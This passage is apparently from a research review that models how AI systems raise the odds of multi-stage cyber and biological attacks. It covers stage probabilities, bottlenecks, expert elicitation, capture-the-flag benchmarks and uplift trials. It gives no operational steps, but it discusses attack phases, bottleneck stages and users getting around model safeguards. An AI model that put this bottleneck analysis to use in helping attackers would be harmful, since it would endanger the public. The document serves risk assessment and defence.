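| 2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | × 1.13 | × 1.25 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | × 1.50 | × 2.00 | 25.6% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | × 1.33 | × 1.67 | 18.2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | × 1.21 | × 1.43 | 12.3% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | × 1.50 | × 2.00 | 25.6% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.90 | × 1.13 | × 1.25 | 7.4% |
| Whole attack | 6.0% | 29.4% | × 4.9 | × 16.5 | 100% |

At baseline, the attacker has a better than even chance of passing most of the individual stages, but the whole attack succeeds only 6.0 percent of the time. If the AI system helps only at stage 3, the whole-attack probability rises to 9.1 percent. Help at every stage raises it to 29.4 percent, about 4.9 times the baseline, although no single stage's probability rises by more than half.

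A stage's probability cannot exceed 1, so help at a stage with baseline probability p can multiply the whole-attack probability by at most 1/p. Perfect help at stage 1 would raise the whole-attack probability from 6.0 to 6.7 percent, while perfect help at stage 3 would raise it to 12.1 percent. The stages with low probabilities are therefore the bottlenecks. Perfect help at both stages with a baseline probability of 0.5 would give 24.2 percent, still less than the 29.4 percent from moderate help at every stage.

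The ceiling of 1/p assumes that help at one stage leaves the conditional probabilities at the others unchanged. In the group of experts and novices, 26 percent passed the first stage, so this formula gives a ceiling of 100/26, or 3.8. But if an AI system carried all 100 attackers through the first stage, only 26 would pass the second, compared with the 17 who passed both without help. The gain is only 1.5 because most of the attackers who needed help with the first stage are novices who fail the second. The chain rule gives the exact ceiling. Since the stages can be counted in any order, the analyst can put the assisted stage last, and the largest possible gain is then 1 divided by the chance of passing that stage given success at all the others. In the mixed group, 17 of the 26 attackers who can pass the second stage also pass the first without help, so the ceiling is 26/17, or 1.5.

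Some analysts identify bottlenecks by resources instead of probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rodriguez and others that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of the attack's estimated resources. Murray and colleagues emphasise likelihood, which they think may apply more widely across types of risk. The two measures can give different results. A slow stage that never fails, like the carpenter's letter-writing, has a ceiling of 1 and so does not appear as a bottleneck in a table of probabilities.

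Multiplication also compounds errors. If experts overestimate the chance of success by a tenth at each of seven stages, the product is 1.1 to the seventh power, or about 1.95, times the correct value. If they underestimate by a tenth each time, the product is less than half the correct value. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but experts who share an opinion about how much AI helps are likely to err in the same direction.

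### Dividing the credit among stages

Helping one stage at a time does not show how much each stage contributes to the rise from 6.0 to 29.4 percent. The seven separate gains add up to 11.2 percentage points, while the actual rise is 23.4. The rest comes from improving the stages together, since an improvement at stage 3 raises the whole-attack probability more when more attackers get through the other stages.

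The credit for a stage therefore depends on when the analyst adds it. Help at stage 3 adds 3.0 points if it comes first and 9.8 points if it comes last. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint result fairly by averaging what each contributor adds over every possible order of adding them.

When the stage probabilities are multiplied together, the calculation is short if the analyst divides the logarithm of the uplift among the stages. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each stage adds the logarithm of its own gain whatever the order, and the average over all orders is that same number. The natural logarithm of stage 3's gain of 1.5 is 0.405, and that of the whole attack's gain is 1.582. Stage 3's share is therefore 0.405/1.582, the 25.6 percent in the table.

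Shapley's method requires the full averaging when applied to percentage points, and it gives slightly different shares, such as 25.3 percent for stage 3. The difference grows when the gains are less even. If the chances of two stages rise by factors of 1.5 and 4 from a joint baseline of 10 percent, the stage with the smaller gain gets 25 percent of the credit when gains are measured in percentage points and 23 percent when they are measured in logarithms. Logarithms fail when a stage's baseline chance is zero, because an AI system that makes an impossible stage possible has an infinite gain.

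### From probability to expected harm

A whole-attack probability describes one attempt. To get the harm expected in a year, Anterola and colleagues multiply three numbers for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this product once with AI and once without, subtract, and add up the differences across the types of attack. Murray and colleagues use the same product but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

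Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $1 million. With the seven-stage baseline, the expected harm is 200 × 0.0605 × $1 million, or about $12 million. Help at every stage raises it to $59 million. If the AI system also saves enough time for attackers to make twice as many attempts, it rises to $118 million. On a logarithmic scale, as before, the doubling of attempts accounts for about 30 percent of the total increase, more than any single stage. Murray and colleagues also divide uplift among all of these factors in their estimates for real types of cyberattack, discussed later.

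The harm in this formula is the average over successful attacks, and an average over all attackers gives a different answer. Suppose 50 amateurs succeed 1 percent of the time and do $10,000 of damage per success, while 50 professionals succeed 20 percent of the time and do $1 million. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected harm is about $10 million, nearly all from the professionals. Multiplying 100 attempts by the average chance of success and the average damage gives only $5.3 million. Calculating the harm separately for amateurs and professionals avoids this error.

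Expected harm also leaves out how harm is distributed across possible outcomes. A thousand small thefts and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster can have the same expected harm. The methodology by Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimates that distribution. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and records the total each time. This gives estimates such as "an X percent chance of more than $Y of damage a year".

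### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

The probabilities so far have been for a typical attacker. In *Who Should We Fear More* (*Health Security*, 2020), Sandberg and Nelson vary them by attacker to examine whether the greater biological danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few organisations with many.

Their chain runs from an actor's intent to a biological event. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists its stages as a malicious or misguided intention, a biological idea, biological data such as a genome, a living organism, culturing and testing, and dispersal. An actor must pass all N stages. Sandberg and Nelson give each actor a single number x, called power, and assume that the chance of passing a stage rises with power along an S-shaped curve:

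p(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 × tanh(g × (x − x0))

Since tanh rises from −1 to 1, p rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty x0 is the power at which an actor has a 50% chance of passing, and the sharpness g determines how quickly the chance rises around that point. Stages are independent for a given actor, so an actor who faces N equally hard stages passes them all with probability p(x)^N.

The second assumption is that power follows a power law, as wealth roughly does. The number of actors with power x is proportional to x^(−a) for some positive number a, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. Multiplying the number of actors by their chance of success shows where a successful attack would probably come from:

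successful attackers with power x ∝ x^(−a) × p(x)^N

Weak actors are far more numerous than strong ones, but each additional stage multiplies their chance of success by another low probability. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that if a biological event did occur, the perpetrator would probably be highly powered. As the number of stages falls, weaker actors can quickly become more likely perpetrators than stronger ones. If the stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one is an actor's main limit.

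Invented numbers show how these results arise. Take 10,000 actors with power 1, 100 with power 10, and one with power 100. Set the difficulty at 10 and the sharpness at 0.1. The weak actors then pass a stage 14 percent of the time, the middling ones 50 percent, and the strong one almost always. If everyone makes one attempt, the expected numbers of successes are:

| Chain | Weak (10,000 actors) | Middling (100) | Strong (1) | Total |
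|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 equal stages | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| 5 equal stages | 0.57 | 3.13 | 1.00 | 4.7 |
| 3 equal stages | 28.5 | 12.5 | 1.00 | 42.0 |
| 7 stages, one with difficulty 40 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 stages, one with difficulty 40 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

With seven equal stages, the single strong actor is the most likely source of an attack. With three, weak actors account for two-thirds of the successes, and the expected total is more than 20 times higher. The strong actor's expected number of successes stays at one because that actor already passes every stage. In this model, easier stages help weaker actors, and uplift from AI would do the same.

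The last two rows show how much the result depends on the stages being equally hard. One stage with difficulty 40 stops nearly everyone but the strong actor. Removing four stages raised the total from 1.8 to 42 in the equal chain, but removing four easier stages here raises it only from 1.0 to 1.1.

The model assumes that stages are independent for each actor, but an actor's power affects every stage, so the stages are not independent across the population. In the first row of the table, about 15 percent of all actors pass the first stage, while 68 percent of those who reach the seventh stage pass it, because most of the weak actors have dropped out by then. Applying the 15 percent pass rate to all seven stages would give 0.014 expected successes instead of 1.8. Most of the danger in the seven-stage chain comes from differences in power between actors, which a model of one average attacker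 would miss.

The S-shaped curve fits intention poorly. A well-funded laboratory is better than a hobbyist at growing an organism but no more likely to want to harm anyone, and a government has more to lose from being caught. If the curve applies to intention too, the model overstates the share of powerful actors.

### One stage that is much harder than the rest

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that one stage, testing how an agent spreads, dominates the difficulty of an attack. He considers only agents that could cause a global catastrophe, which he says must spread by themselves and be new to the defenders. He argues that nobody can calculate from an agent's design how it will spread, because that depends mostly on the hosts and the environment. The agent has to be tested in the world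 or something close to it, which is slow and expensive. He estimates that this is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than earlier stages, and he doubts that AI can make it easier, because the obstacle is a lack of data. On his view, only a highly resourced actor who means to do harm could build such an agent.

Montague based the figures on judgement rather than measurement, and his argument doesn't cover smaller attacks such as those Aum Shinrikyo attempted. He presents his result as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says held that most of the danger comes from the many weak actors. According to their abstract, that is true only when the chain is short, and they expect a powerful perpetrator when there are many stages. Montague's dominant stage therefore supports their finding that the hardest stage limits the attacker.

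His model conflicts with their assumption of separate stages. He holds that testing and dispersal trade off, because the less an agent spreads by itself, the more work the attacker must put into dispersing it. If so, an analyst who estimates the two difficulties separately could pair easy testing with easy dispersal, a combination no real attacker could have.

Making four of seven stages easier may therefore raise the expected number of successes a great deal or hardly at all. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, could make four of the chain's seven stages easier. They cite Sandberg and Nelson for the claim that this in effect shortens the chain. In the invented example, halving the difficulty of four of the seven equal stages raises the expected successes from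 1.8 to 4.8, about as much as removing two stages, though weak actors still account for only about 5 percent of successes. If a much harder stage remains, the gain nearly disappears. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, and they did not measure how much ESM3 helps or whether it helps with the hardest stage, so the claim that the chain gets shorter depends on both of these unknowns.

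## Measuring AI assistance at each stage of a cyberattack

Two research groups have tried to measure how much AI helps at each stage of a cyberattack and which stages hold attackers back. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind estimated the cost of each phase of an attack and tested an AI system on the skills that the expensive phases require. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, asked experts to use AI test scores to estimate attackers' chances of success at each stage.

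### The price of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analyze AI misuse in terms of how it changes the cost of attacks. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, so attacks that rely on one have mostly been limited to well-funded groups. If AI makes the slow phases cheap, more people can afford to attack. The DeepMind researchers propose tracking this change the way statisticians track inflation, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and repeatedly estimating the cost of each.

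To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 instances in which people had tried to use AI in a cyberattack, including the activity of known hacking groups from over 20 countries on Google's own Gemini. These users wanted help at every phase of the cyber kill chain. Some looked up a target's staff, some asked for more persuasive fraud emails, and some wanted to pick out the sensitive documents in a large store of files. The researchers combined these cases with records of breaches and settled on seven types of attack:

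- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

They favoured types that are common, do serious damage and stand to gain from AI. Because of the last criterion, the basket can't show how much AI changes cyberattacks overall. The 12,000 cases show where attackers look for help but not how often the help worked. Some entries in the basket are only parts of an attack. Murray and colleagues, who used the basket as a starting point for their own models, point out that phishing is just one step.

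To find bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten security specialists at Google to assess 13 major attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. For each phase, the specialists estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

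| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

Most of an attack's cost comes before the attacker sends anything to the victim. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36 percent less, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were free too, it would pay for 2.2 times as many. These figures apply to an attacker as capable as a Google engineer. A criminal who can't write malware at all would gain far more from an AI system that can.

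The sample of thirteen attacks is also small. Leaving out the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers the last phase's share from 17.6 to 11 percent.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges

DeepMind tested the bottleneck skills with 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. The challenges came from the private library of the security company Pattern Labs, which reduces the risk that an AI system had seen them in training. For each challenge, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash got a goal, a description of the system and at most 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard. It often failed because it made simple errors in its commands or tried small variations of an approach that did not work.

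Rodriguez and colleagues report results for four groups of skills that cut across the seven phases. Gemini solved 40 percent of the challenges on operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30 percent on writing malware, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting software flaws. The groups are small, since the exact figure for exploitation, 6.25 percent, could be one success in 16 challenges. The ranking would also reflect any difference in difficulty between the groups.

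The researchers link the skill of avoiding detection mainly to installation and to command and control, the two phases they estimate to be cheapest. Together these phases make up less than a tenth of an average attack's cost, so AI could save little money there. Evasion may matter more to an attack's chance of success, which a ranking of phases by cost does not measure. An intruder caught in a cheap phase still loses everything spent on the earlier ones.

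Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale, but didn't give them breakthrough capabilities. That describes the systems of early 2025. Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, gives an idea of the change since. According to Murray and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran later that year, and newer systems have since solved almost all of the benchmark. Cybench's tasks differ from DeepMind's 50 challenges, so we can't use these scores to predict how a current system would do on DeepMind's set, but the improvement makes the 11 out of 50 a poor guide to what AI can do for an attacker now.

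### A pilot with one stage

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, was SaferAI's first attempt to convert a solve rate into a chance of success in a real attack. In its scenario, a criminal group uses email to break into a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or money. The study covered only the malware stage. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success at that stage, without AI, at 25 percent.

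The researchers picked five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team's time on each, as recorded by Cybench, ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that could solve that task but none harder. They estimated 30 to 35 percent with the AI systems of the time, and 40 to 65 percent with a system that could solve the hardest tasks. If the other stages stay the same, a rise from 25 to 35 percent multiplies the probability that the whole attack succeeds by 1.4, and a rise from 25 to 65 percent multiplies it by 2.6.

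The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Seven experts completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The experts had about 15 minutes per task. They saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt that the order nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates grew further apart. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of one group gave 55 to 60 percent, and the two in the other gave 33 percent. Members of the first group reasoned that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a system that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Members of the second thought that real malware development is messier than any puzzle and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI system. Both groups had the same information about the tasks but disagreed about what it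 meant for a real attack. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more challenges of this kind would not help, and they recommended tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies.

### Nine scenarios and their stages

SaferAI's full project covers nine scenarios, each with its own attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues rate the attackers on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, from hobbyists at level 1 to the top cyber units of leading states at level 5. The last column shows how their estimates of yearly damage by attackers using 2025 AI compare with the baseline.

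| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated risk with the AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing to redirect the payment of invoices | Higher (the largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Denial of service | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
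| 4 | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a major power company | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

For each scenario, the researchers went through the 14 tactics then listed in MITRE ATT&CK and kept a tactic as a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. They often set the chance of success at Reconnaissance and Resource Development, which includes preparing tools, to 100 percent, since an attacker who fails at these never launches an attack. They modeled such failures as fewer attempts per year, and careless preparation as a lower chance of success at later stages. They sometimes set Defense Evasion to 100 percent too, because the chances of success at the other tactics already account for the risk of detection.

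The choice avoids counting the same obstacle twice, but it makes AI help with preparation hard to see. DeepMind estimates that reconnaissance and weaponization make up 55 percent of the cost of an average attack. An expert who thinks AI will make preparation much cheaper has to remember to account for this when estimating the number of attempts or the chance that some later tactic succeeds.

Murray and colleagues publish one scenario in full, a ransomware attack on a smaller firm. A criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. At baseline, the group has a 60 percent chance of getting in, 50 percent of running its code, 70 percent of gaining higher privileges, 65 percent of spreading through the network, and 80 percent of encrypting the files and disabling the backups. These multiply to about 11 percent. The remaining stages, such as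 collecting files and keeping contact with the malware, have chances of around 90 percent and bring the total down to 6.4 percent. With 10 such groups each making 200 attempts a year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected damage is roughly $102 million a year.

These inputs come from government agencies, security companies and press reports, which mostly cover successful attacks. Failures are hard to count here too, because criminals don't publish them and victims often keep quiet or never notice an attempt. The sources for other inputs disagree widely. For the share of ransomware victims who pay, the researchers chose 30 percent, in line with two sources, over a survey's 56 percent.

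### Human and simulated experts

For this scenario, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They used a two-round Delphi study, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor, experts gave a best guess, a range and their confidence that the truth lay within it. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates per round. To limit the work, the researchers left any stage with a baseline chance of success of at least 85 percent at its baseline value. Perfect help at one such stage could multiply the probability of the whole attack by at most 1.18, but leaving several stages at baseline has a larger effect. In the ransomware chain, these stages cap the probability of the whole attack succeeding at about 59 percent, however capable the AI system becomes.

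The discussion between the two rounds brought out why the experts disagreed:

- *Number of attackers.* Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is trust. LockBit, once the largest such operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI does nothing about that. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code.
- *Getting in.* The hardest test tasks involve exploiting flaws in web software, which is how this group enters a network. Some experts therefore thought that a system able to solve them would bring the chance close to 100 percent.
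- *Spreading through the network.* A system that can work through hours of trial and error could help a lot, but trial and error can also set off alarms.
- *Extortion.* The experts differed here more than at almost any other stage. Some expected AI to find more damaging data and write better demands. Others said that payment depends on company policy, and that a system good at programming may be no better at negotiating.

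Repeating the study for the remaining eight scenarios would have taken months, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts instead. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, and asked it for estimates in each role. A human specialist then checked whether the uplift values were plausible.

The simulated experts also assessed the ransomware scenario so that the researchers could compare their estimates with those of the human experts. Their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, differed far more and were up to 70 percent lower. Because the model multiplies these quantities, the gaps compound, and the human experts estimated a much larger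 rise in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues think their totals for the other scenarios may therefore be too low. Close agreement among the five simulated experts is also weak evidence, because they all came from the same AI system. They sometimes estimated a lower uplift from an AI that could solve a harder test task, although the prompt told them that this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

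### From test scores to stage probabilities

The researchers combined the estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities linked by arrows in which the probability of each quantity depends only on those with arrows leading to it. The network starts with two test scores, which are the hardest tasks an AI system can solve on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws drawn from programmes that pay people to report them. Arrows lead from these scores to the chance of success at each stage and to the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars.

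To calculate the risk, a computer again draws values from the experts' ranges many times. Each round uses one randomly chosen expert's ranges for every stage, so an expert who is optimistic about AI at one stage remains so at the others. It is a separate question how far a shared test score also accounts for the dependence between stages in a real attack.

The network's input is the hardest task that an AI system can solve, but real systems solve some hard tasks and fail easier ones. In the best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of, a system solved five tasks, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 on their list of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved two of those and three much harder ones. They call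 the procedure imperfect. They also expected the result to understate what AI could do at the time, because the BountyBench leaderboard did not yet include newer systems.

### Estimated uplift

In the models, the AI of 2025 raises risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and a system that saturates both benchmarks raises it further. Murray and colleagues used Shapley's method to divide the change in risk among four factors (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage), and none was the main driver across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts attract more police attention and require more equipment.

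The method probably explains part of the two decreases, in ransomware against large firms and in espionage. The simulated experts did argue that current AI tools could slow down or mislead a very capable attacker. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone lowers the mean. The researchers calculate the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest of 40, giving a mean of 13.5. If an expert thinks AI changes nothing but gives a range of 5 to 15 around the same 10, the mean drops to 10, and the model records a 26 percent fall.

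The report's summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics that gained most, while its results section adds Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. More importantly, in the ransomware scenario the researchers asked for new estimates only for these five ATT&CK tactics and the extortion stage. The other tactics kept their baseline values, so they could not have shown a gain. The ranking also varies between scenarios. Initial Access is among the biggest contributors in many but has a negative share in some.

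The paired scenarios, meant to detect target uplift, gave mixed results. As AI improved, more groups used ransomware against small firms, while the number attacking large firms hardly rose. Among power companies, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, because the estimates vary widely. For ransomware against smaller firms, given the AI of 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of yearly damage run from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. The researchers think the models are more useful for comparing scenarios and seeing the direction of change, although the effect of narrow ranges shows that even the direction can be wrong.

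### Benchmarks as indicators for stages

Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected all but two, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI system to grade the answers. In the ransomware model, they use BountyBench as a proxy for getting in, running code and gaining privileges, as well as for the numbers of attackers and attempts. They use Cybench for spreading through the network, encrypting files, extortion and the size of the damage.

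Some of these matches are loose. The researchers matched extortion to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt the files, which may affect the negotiation. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this stage. They also found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or money. Yet the largest estimated uplift is for an amateur who redirects invoices by phishing, and the simulated experts attributed it mainly to AI's ability to write personal emails and collect information about victims. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests those skills, so that estimate rests on the estimators' general impression of AI.

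The models assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous abilities, because determined users have been able to get around safeguards. They also assume that defenders don't respond, although defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws. These assumptions suit a study of what AI could do for attackers, but they make the totals too high as forecasts wherever safeguards hold or defenders adapt.

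Cybench's saturation has weakened the method in another way. In late 2025, the saturated level described a hypothetical future system. For the stages tied to Cybench, it now describes existing systems, and the model has no higher level. If an AI system became much better at spreading through a computer network, its Cybench score would be the same as today's systems', and so would the model's estimate of the attacker's chance of success at that stage. To capture the improvement, the researchers would need a harder benchmark and new expert estimates based on it.

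## Measuring AI assistance at each stage of biological weapons work

Researchers cannot stage a whole biological attack as a test, so most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from uplift studies, in which some participants get an AI system and the others have only the internet. Most of these studies use written tasks, and very few test laboratory work.

### The first studies of planning

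OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each participant received one written task for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release. Specialists graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

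Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. GPT-4 saved no time. It seems to have helped most at magnification and formulation, where students who used it did about as well as experts who didn't. Experts may have gained more on average because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refused some of them.

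For security, each of the five tasks concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. A participant's work at one stage therefore never depended on their work at the stage before. The scores measure each stage separately, so they can't be used to estimate the conditional probabilities that a chain requires.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, studied planning in more depth for RAND. Teams playing attackers each wrote a plan for a biological attack, spending up to 80 hours per member over seven weeks. The main comparison has 12 teams in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI system from the summer of 2023. Biologists and security specialists scored the biological and operational feasibility of each plan from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined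 the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. One AI-assisted team scored 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, for a combined score of 2.37 rather than the ordinary average of 2.88.

Plans from teams with AI scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without it scored 3.52. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about two out of three such experiments. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7. But with 12 teams, the experiment could detect only large effects. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so AI would have had to change the average score by roughly a full point for the difference to be statistically significant.

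A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or AI had an AI system and produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. The best plan came from another extra team, whose members knew AI systems very well but had no background in biology. According to Mouton and colleagues, the team owed its score mainly to careful reading of published research. Its plan also did not go through the final round of expert discussion, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

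Matthew Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either study as conclusive, and newer AI systems soon made both out of date. OpenAI repeated the five-stage test with GPT-4o and still rated the biological risk as low. Results had changed by 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift in Anthropic's trials notable and say it contributed to the stricter protections around Claude Opus 4. They add that the leading AI system of 2025 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical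 troubleshooting.

### Information and the rest of the chain

In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, participants found dangerous instructions and troubleshooting advice online more easily than the researchers had expected, even without AI. Yet biological attacks are very rare. Mouton and colleagues count 36 among the 209,706 terrorist attacks that one database records over 50 years. OpenAI therefore reasoned that the bottleneck is more likely to be something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or expertise. This agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of weapons programmes.

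The argument leaves out motive. Attacks may be rare because few people want to carry one out, and a count of attacks can't show whether that is the reason or the stages are very hard. A laboratory trial can avoid this problem for the production stage, because researchers pay people to try, give them the equipment, and record how many succeed.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. For eight weeks they worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and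 measuring RNA. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and let them try as often as they liked.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the strongest AI systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production) as the main outcome.

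Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, all but cloning, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

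AI helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got through every step except the final step of cloning. The AI systems could give good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often made mistakes in cloning, where they had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials. The AI group asked for its cloning materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about equally often.

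Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, probably because video is better at showing what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The results partly support OpenAI's view of information. All 153 participants could search the internet and had a fully equipped laboratory, yet only 9 completed three tasks. But more than half of the participants without AI succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

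### Help with one task and no gain over three

By the chain rule, the AI group could do better at cell culture but no better overall, because completing the core sequence also required passing the other two tasks.

| | Internet group | AI group | AI group relative to internet group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed cell culture | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | × 1.25 |
| Of these, also passed cloning and virus production | 5 of 42 (11.9%) | 4 of 53 (7.5%) | × 0.63 |
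| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | × 0.79 |

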